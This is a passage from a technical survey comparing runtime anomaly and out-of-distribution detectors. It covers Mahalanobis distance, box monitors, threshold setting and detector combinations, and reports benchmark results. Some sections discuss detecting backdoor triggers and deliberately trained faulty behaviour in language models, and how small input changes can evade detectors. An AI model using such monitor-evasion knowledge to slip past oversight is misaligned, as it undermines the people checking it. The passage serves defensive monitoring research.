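*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest kind of covariance matrix, with only the variance of each coordinate. The method looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and for other inputs that cause misbehaviour. At the last token of the prompt, it takes the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and computes

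$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the means and standard deviations of the coordinates on clean data. Taking the difference also cancels any large value that stays the same from one layer to the next. The method then combines the scores of all layers, using a shrinkage estimate of how they vary together.

The backdoor signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle-to-late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Monitoring every layer was therefore necessary, because a designer who chose a layer on one model could miss the signal on another.

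For text, one must also choose which tokens' activations to use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a detector for a model that screens prompts, averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer. It then takes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the nearer of two means, one for safe and one for unsafe prompts. Averaging can hide a brief anomaly, since one unusual token among 100 moves the average by only a hundredth of its own deviation.

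*VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead computes a distance for each token. It monitors models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and warns when a task is likely to fail. The study compared the Mahalanobis distance with two methods that train an extra network, and recommends the distance as a default because it needs no additional training and is much simpler to implement.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is used to detect when a model produces its output for an unusual reason, even if the input looks ordinary. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

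The detectors were fitted to easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested on whether they could tell faulty reasoning from correct reasoning on hard questions with new names. On most topics, they did better in an earlier version of the task that used only one name of each kind, probably because they could recognise the name.

The best reported results came from detectors that used unlabelled test data, including examples of the faulty behaviour, as well as trusted data. One of these detectors combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction where the test data vary most compared with the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. Detectors fitted only to trusted data, as novelty detectors normally are, did somewhat worse. On Llama, average AUROC was below 80% on every topic except arithmetic, and often close to chance. Johnston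 and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but are not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

The choice of detector often mattered less than the model and the topic. Results for the Mahalanobis distance and a neighbour-based score had a correlation of 0.97, and detection generally worked best where a flat boundary could separate the two kinds of activation. This suggests that many failures came from the activations rather than from how the detectors compared them.

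*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found signs of the same limit. Activations for many of the unfamiliar text collections looked similar to those for the training data, which the study attributes to the model discarding distinctions that its training did not require. The study still improved detection by combining a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, with a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how unexpected the text is. Together they caught 7 percentage points more of the misaligned responses on average than the guard model alone, and did better on all but one collection. The Mahalanobis distance helped most when the activations lay far from the line between typical safe and unsafe texts.

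A detector can work without the monitored model's activations. *Trust The Typical* (2026) turns prompts into vectors with three separate models, then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to data from safe prompts only. This may recognise unusual text even when the monitored model processes it as ordinary, but it cannot detect when that model processes ordinary text in an unusual way.

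There is little evidence for box monitors on language models. LoRA-BAM draws boxes around activations, but only for models adapted to a particular subject. Johnston and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and counted the active features that were never active on trusted data. This is an exceedance count for features whose familiar range is exactly zero. Hinkamp and colleagues mention language models only as future work for their quantile ranges. No published study appears to compare min–max boxes, quantile ranges and the Mahalanobis distance on the same language-model activations, or to test whether boxes work better on the neurons inside the blocks than on the residual stream.

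## How the methods compare when tested together

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared BBAS, their scored version of the box monitor, with other detectors on OpenOOD, using the same trained networks. They ran BBAS themselves and took the other results from the benchmark's leaderboard or the original papers. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, and on ImageNet-1K with a 50-layer ResNet and with ViT-B/16, a transformer. SCALE, which earlier sections did not cover, rescales each input's activations and then computes a score from the resulting logits.

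| Detector | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet ResNet, far | ImageNet ResNet, near | ImageNet ViT, far | ImageNet ViT, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 77.8% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 58.7% | 74.3% | 55.4% | 92.6% | 79.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.9% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 77.0% | 92.6% | 80.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.4% | 80.2% | 90.2% | 71.1% | 90.8% | 74.1% |
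| ViM | 81.7% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 81.0% | 96.5% | 81.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Box count, predicted class | 88.0% | 77.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Box count, averaged over classes | 88.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

The ranking depends heavily on the network. Of the detectors compared here, the Mahalanobis distance was the worst with the ImageNet ResNet, but with the transformer it came within 0.3 points of the best far-OOD result. SCALE was the best with the ImageNet ResNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the softmax baseline (86.4% against 90.7% on far-OOD images). ASH, the method SCALE builds on, fell from 95.7% on far-OOD images with the ImageNet ResNet to 51.6% with the transformer, close to chance.

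Near-OOD images remain difficult for every method. With the ImageNet ResNet, SCALE, the averaged box count and the relative Mahalanobis distance were the only detectors in the table to beat the softmax baseline on AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, SCALE missed 60% of near-OOD images. The averaged box count had an AUROC 2.6 points higher than the softmax baseline but missed slightly more near-OOD images at that false-alarm rate (66.2% versus 65.7%).

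### Where the box score's lead comes from

With the ImageNet ResNet, averaging the box count over classes raised AUROC by about three points on both far-OOD and near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10 it left AUROC almost unchanged. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's many similar classes, which make the predicted class less reliable. But averaging also adds information about the classifier's confidence, which the distance-based detectors in the table do not use. Separating the two effects would require averaging those detectors' scores in the same way.

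The box scores also used more layers than the nearest-neighbour detector, which used only one. With the ResNets, they used the last hidden layer and one or two convolutional layers. Using the last hidden layer alone, the box count reached 83.5% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 (see the layer comparison in the previous section). That is only about one point above nearest neighbours, so most of the lead in the table comes from the extra layers. On CIFAR-10, the single-layer box count scored slightly below nearest neighbours on both kinds of OOD image.

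The transformer results are better evidence for boxes because the box scores in those tests used only the last block's output. Even without averaging, the box count beat every other method in the table on near-OOD images, but it was about two points behind the Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images.

All of these box results are based on exceedance counts. The main comparison did not include the original monitor, which only accepts or warns, or Mahalanobis++, which outperformed the standard Mahalanobis distance on most networks.

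### A test by other researchers

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors, including the original box monitor. The user names the kinds of novel input that matter most and sets a minimum share of familiar inputs that the monitor must accept. The tool then tries different settings and keeps the best. It can also generate altered versions of the familiar images, for example by adding noise or inverting the colours.

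In one experiment, each monitor on an MNIST network was tuned to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of familiar digits. The table shows the share of images each monitor flagged. The energy score measures confidence using all the logits.

| Images | Box monitor | Gaussian monitor | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits (false alarms) | 9% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% | 17% |
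| House numbers | 2% | 93% | 38% |
| Clothing | 1% | 91% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 1% | 91% | 31% |
| Digits with added noise | 9% | 29% | 8% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On the four novel collections, the box monitor did worse than flagging 9% of all images at random, which would have caught about 9% of the novel ones. This is consistent with the findings of Wu and colleagues, whose boxes also accepted many pictures of clothes as digits. The box and Gaussian monitors were no more likely to warn on noisy digits than on clean ones.

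These figures do not rank the methods fairly. The Gaussian monitor raised three times as many false alarms as the boxes, and the tool chose the settings by random search, which can miss good settings. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor outperformed the others on most noisy and altered digits. The test is also not fully independent, because two of the tool's developers had worked on the Gaussian monitor.

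The software probably reversed the sign of some scores in their AUROC table, which covers most of the other methods. Nearest neighbours got 2% for CIFAR-10 photographs, ViM got 3% and the Gaussian monitor got 6%. An AUROC this low means that a detector separated familiar images from new ones almost perfectly but scored the familiar ones as more unusual. The Gaussian monitor got this result even though it flagged 99% of the same kind of photographs in the experiment above.

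The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 100% for these photographs on a graphics processor and 46% on an ordinary processor. Azeem and colleagues traced the difference to rounding differences of about one in a million, which changed entries of the estimated covariance matrix by up to 10,000. The network had only 100 neurons per layer, so this method can have numerical problems even in small layers. A designer should check that small changes in the arithmetic barely change the scores.

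The box monitor has no result on CIFAR-10 because it ran out of memory. Boxes take up little memory, so the clustering or the implementation probably caused the problem.

### Failures behind good averages

An average over thousands of novel images can hide an almost complete failure on one kind. *In or Out?* reports results separately for each of the 64 novel categories in NINCO. The detector with the best average result in that study was the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer first trained on a larger collection, ImageNet-21K. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, probably because ImageNet has a class for bagels. The seals can be recognised, since a classifier trained on the larger collection correctly named 92% of them as fur seals.

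Some supposedly novel images also contain familiar objects. The study checked 400 random images from each of several test collections and found a known ImageNet class in 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, after setting unclear cases aside. OpenOOD uses a version of SSB-hard with 980 of the original 1,000 categories as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If the share is about the same there, even a perfect detector would score no better than chance on those images, and its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about

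$$0.584 \times 100\% + 0.416 \times 50\% \approx 79\%.$$

Averaging this with a perfect result on NINCO, which contains no known classes, gives a ceiling of roughly 90% for near-OOD images, so SCALE's 81.4% is closer to the best possible result than it looks. The errors also distort comparisons, because they lower better detectors' scores more. Removing the familiar objects from two contaminated collections reduced the Mahalanobis distance's miss rate by 26 and 33 points, but the softmax baseline's by only 20 and 26 points.

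### Simple images as unit tests

*In or Out?* also describes the 17 kinds of synthetic image that Müller and Hein later used to test Mahalanobis++. Each kind is a separate unit test of 400 images, with the same 10% limit on how many a detector may accept. Results on natural photographs are easier to average, but a broken or covered camera can realistically produce black or white images.

ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax baseline rejected them all. With the vision transformer that did best on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance passed all the tests for which the study gives detailed figures, but ViM accepted every white image.

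A detector can pass one test and fail a very similar one. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger collection, ViM accepted only 0.5% of images in the general single-colour test but accepted every black image. Averaging results over the 17 tests would hide such a failure, so the study recommends reporting how many tests a detector fails. Measuring the angle between a vector and the class means was more reliable on these images but still failed several tests on 7 of the 26 networks.

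Neither OpenOOD nor the unit tests show how often inputs like A, B and C occur, because both group novel inputs by what the images contain rather than by how their activation vectors are unusual. Images of a single colour often produce short activation vectors, which makes them somewhat like C. But these vectors are not necessarily near the mean, because a ReLU network's mean activation vector is not zero.

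The results for RangeAD's quantile bounds and for channel pairs in the Gram matrix detector are only indirect evidence about A and B. A more direct test would measure the Mahalanobis distances and exceedance counts of the images that a box monitor misses. If most had large distances but no neurons outside the box, the box's shape would explain the misses. If they looked ordinary by every measure, the network would probably have discarded the difference between them and familiar images.

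### Setting a threshold

A benchmark can compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The usual method is to score n familiar inputs that played no part in training or building the detector, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new familiar input comes from the same source, its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most α. This holds for any score, however badly its assumptions fit the data.

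With 1,000 held-out inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 991st-lowest score. The 1% limit holds on average over possible sets of held-out inputs. For any one set, the long-run false-alarm rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%, so a designer who needs a firm limit should use more data or a stricter threshold. A 1% limit requires at least 99 held-out inputs, and a 0.1% limit at least 999.

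Separate thresholds for each class would prevent false alarms from concentrating in a few classes, but setting them requires this much data for every class. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, too few to set a false-alarm limit below about 2%.

The original box monitor has no score, so Azeem and colleagues left it out of their AUROC table. But the enlargement γ that a box would need to include a vector can serve as one. If the predicted class has several boxes, the score is the smallest enlargement among them. Choosing the threshold from held-out scores then widens all the boxes by the amount needed to meet the allowed false-alarm rate. This method can tighten a box that rejects too few inputs only if γ can be negative, which the formula allows for vectors inside the box.

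None of this protects against a change in the familiar data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. One monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of the training images. With four properties, it should flag at most 8% of images from the same source. It flagged 19% of the ordinary test images. These all showed new runways, and some were taken from outside the intended flight positions. The designers had excluded such images from training.

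### Memory and computation

The next table compares the computation needed to check one image using the last hidden layer of the ImageNet ResNet, which has 2,048 neurons. It assumes 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of boxes per class to the square root of the number of training images in the class, which gives 36 here. An operation is one comparison or multiplication.

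| Detector | Numbers stored | Operations per check |
|---|---|---|
| One box per class | 4.1 million | about 4,000 |
| 36 boxes per class, predicted class only | 147 million | about 147,000 |
| 36 boxes per class, averaged over all classes | 147 million | 147 million |
| Mahalanobis | 6.2 million | 6.2 million |
| ViM residual | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all training vectors | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
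| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 26 million | 26 million |

Boxes lose much of their storage advantage when each class has many of them. Here they take up more than 20 times as much space as the Mahalanobis distance, and more than the 1% sample that Sun and colleagues found worked almost as well as the full set. Including the convolutional layer from the main BBAS comparison would take still more space. Boxes still need by far the least computation to check when the detector uses only the predicted class.

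The averaged score loses that advantage too, because it needs the boxes of every class. Skipping classes with negligible probabilities would change the score very little. Yahiaoui and colleagues report scoring the CIFAR-100 test set in 0.8 seconds with the version without averaging.

The network itself needs about 4 billion multiplications per image. Only the full nearest-neighbour search comes close to that, and a search index can reduce the computation it needs. Tuning can take longer than any of these checks. Azeem and colleagues' experiments took between 105 seconds and about 4.7 hours, depending on the network, the monitor and the goal.

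### Combining detectors

If a system warns when either of two detectors does, it catches every novel input that either one catches, but it also raises all their false alarms. If it warns only when both do, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more novel inputs. For example, suppose each detector catches 60% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. Warning when either detector does would catch 84% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 9.75%, while requiring both would catch 36% with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%.

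| Rule | False alarms | Novel inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 60% |
| Warn if either warns | 9.75% | 84% |
| Warn only if both warn | 0.25% | 36% |

These rules can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate. Lowering each detector's rate to about 2.5% brings the rate for "either warns" back to 5%. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, each detector would then catch 48% of novel inputs and the pair would catch 73%. That is 13 percentage points more than a single detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate, down from 24 before the adjustment. Two detectors that make the same errors would give no improvement.

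Methods therefore combine best when they detect different kinds of deviation. For example, a min–max box and a two-sided Mahalanobis distance would together catch A, B, C and a single neuron at 5.0, if the designer divides the allowed false alarms between them.

Dario and colleagues tested such a combination on 2,212 ordinary test images. The runway detector made a mistake on 20.2% of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range, another checked the image properties described above, and a box monitor checked the network's activations just before the output. The system rejected an image if any monitor flagged it. The shares below are calculated from the rates in their results.

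| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flight position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same rate in both columns. The position and image monitors were hardly better than random at predicting mistakes, although this was not their main purpose. The box monitor was clearly better, but it still missed four out of five mistakes. The combined rates are close to the 51% and 40% that independent monitors would produce. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

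The box monitor did badly on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the runway detector was wrong on 82% of images. The box monitor caught only 6% of these mistakes and rejected 46% of the correct outputs. A likely reason is that it checks activations only for runways the detector has found, so it has nothing to check when the detector overlooks a runway. The image-property monitor rejected all of these images, including the 18% that the detector handled correctly.

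The study did not test a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector, so it doesn't show whether boxes were the best choice for the activations. It also counts a warning as correct only if the network made a mistake, so a warning about a novel input that the network handles correctly would count as a false alarm, unlike in OpenOOD.

### Deliberate evasion

Small, deliberate changes to an input may make a novel input look familiar to a detector, or a familiar one look novel. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence, ROSS, that works with an existing score and does not require retraining the network.

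ROSS adds random noise to several copies of the input and scores each copy. It then takes the median score m, which a few extreme values cannot change much. It also calculates the median absolute deviation s, the typical distance of the scores from their median. Stoica and colleagues found that scores usually vary more for novel inputs than for familiar ones. In their convention, a higher score means a more familiar input, and the final score is

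$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0, m-t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right).$$

The threshold t is the value that 95% of held-out familiar inputs exceed, and λ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. For example, with t = 5 and λ = 1, an input with a median of 6 gets a score of 8 if the deviation is 0.5 but 6.5 if it is 2. An input with a median of 4 is below the threshold, so its score stays at 4 however stable it is. Without the threshold, far-OOD inputs with consistently low scores would also get the bonus.

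Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS improved AUROC by up to 40 points over earlier methods and resisted attacks in both directions. These experimental results do not guarantee resistance to every attack. ROSS must also run the network once for each noisy copy of an image, and one illustration in the paper uses 25 copies. More noise made the detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

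Neither part of the score, the median or the deviation, works well alone. On CIFAR-10, the median had an average AUROC of 83.7% and the deviation had 70.5%. Both were computed from a base score called GEN, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. In the OpenOOD comparison, GEN without noise reached 88.2% on near-OOD images and 91.4% on far-OOD images, although the networks may differ.

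### Results on the three test points

The last table shows how each method treats A, B and C. Except where noted, there is one familiar class and the vectors are unnormalised. Only unusually high scores trigger a warning, except in the two-sided test. The results for A and C assume 100 independent neurons, and those for B assume two neurons with a correlation of 0.95.

| Method | A: moderately high everywhere | B: breaks a correlation | C: average everywhere |
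|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max box | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Boxes around k-means clusters | accepts | warns | accepts |
| Exceedance count with 5% and 95% bounds | warns | accepts | accepts |
| Fisher's method | warns | accepts | accepts |
| Simes method, 1% false alarms | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Gram matrix with row sums | warns | accepts | accepts |
| Ball | warns | accepts | accepts |
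| Shell between two balls | warns | accepts | warns |
| Octagon | accepts | warns | accepts |
| Box along principal axes | warns (almost always) | warns | accepts |
| Convex hull | warns | warns | accepts |
| Mahalanobis distance or full Gaussian | warns | warns | accepts |
| Relative Mahalanobis, several classes | depends on the classes | depends on the classes | accepts |
| Mahalanobis++ (normalised vectors) | accepts | warns, but less clearly | accepts |
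| Nearest neighbours or kernel density | warns | warns | accepts |
| ViM residual without the logits | warns | warns | accepts |
| One Gaussian per neuron, log-densities added | warns | accepts | accepts |
| Normalising flow | warns if well fitted | warns if well fitted | accepts |
| Two-sided typicality test with a full Gaussian | warns | warns | warns |
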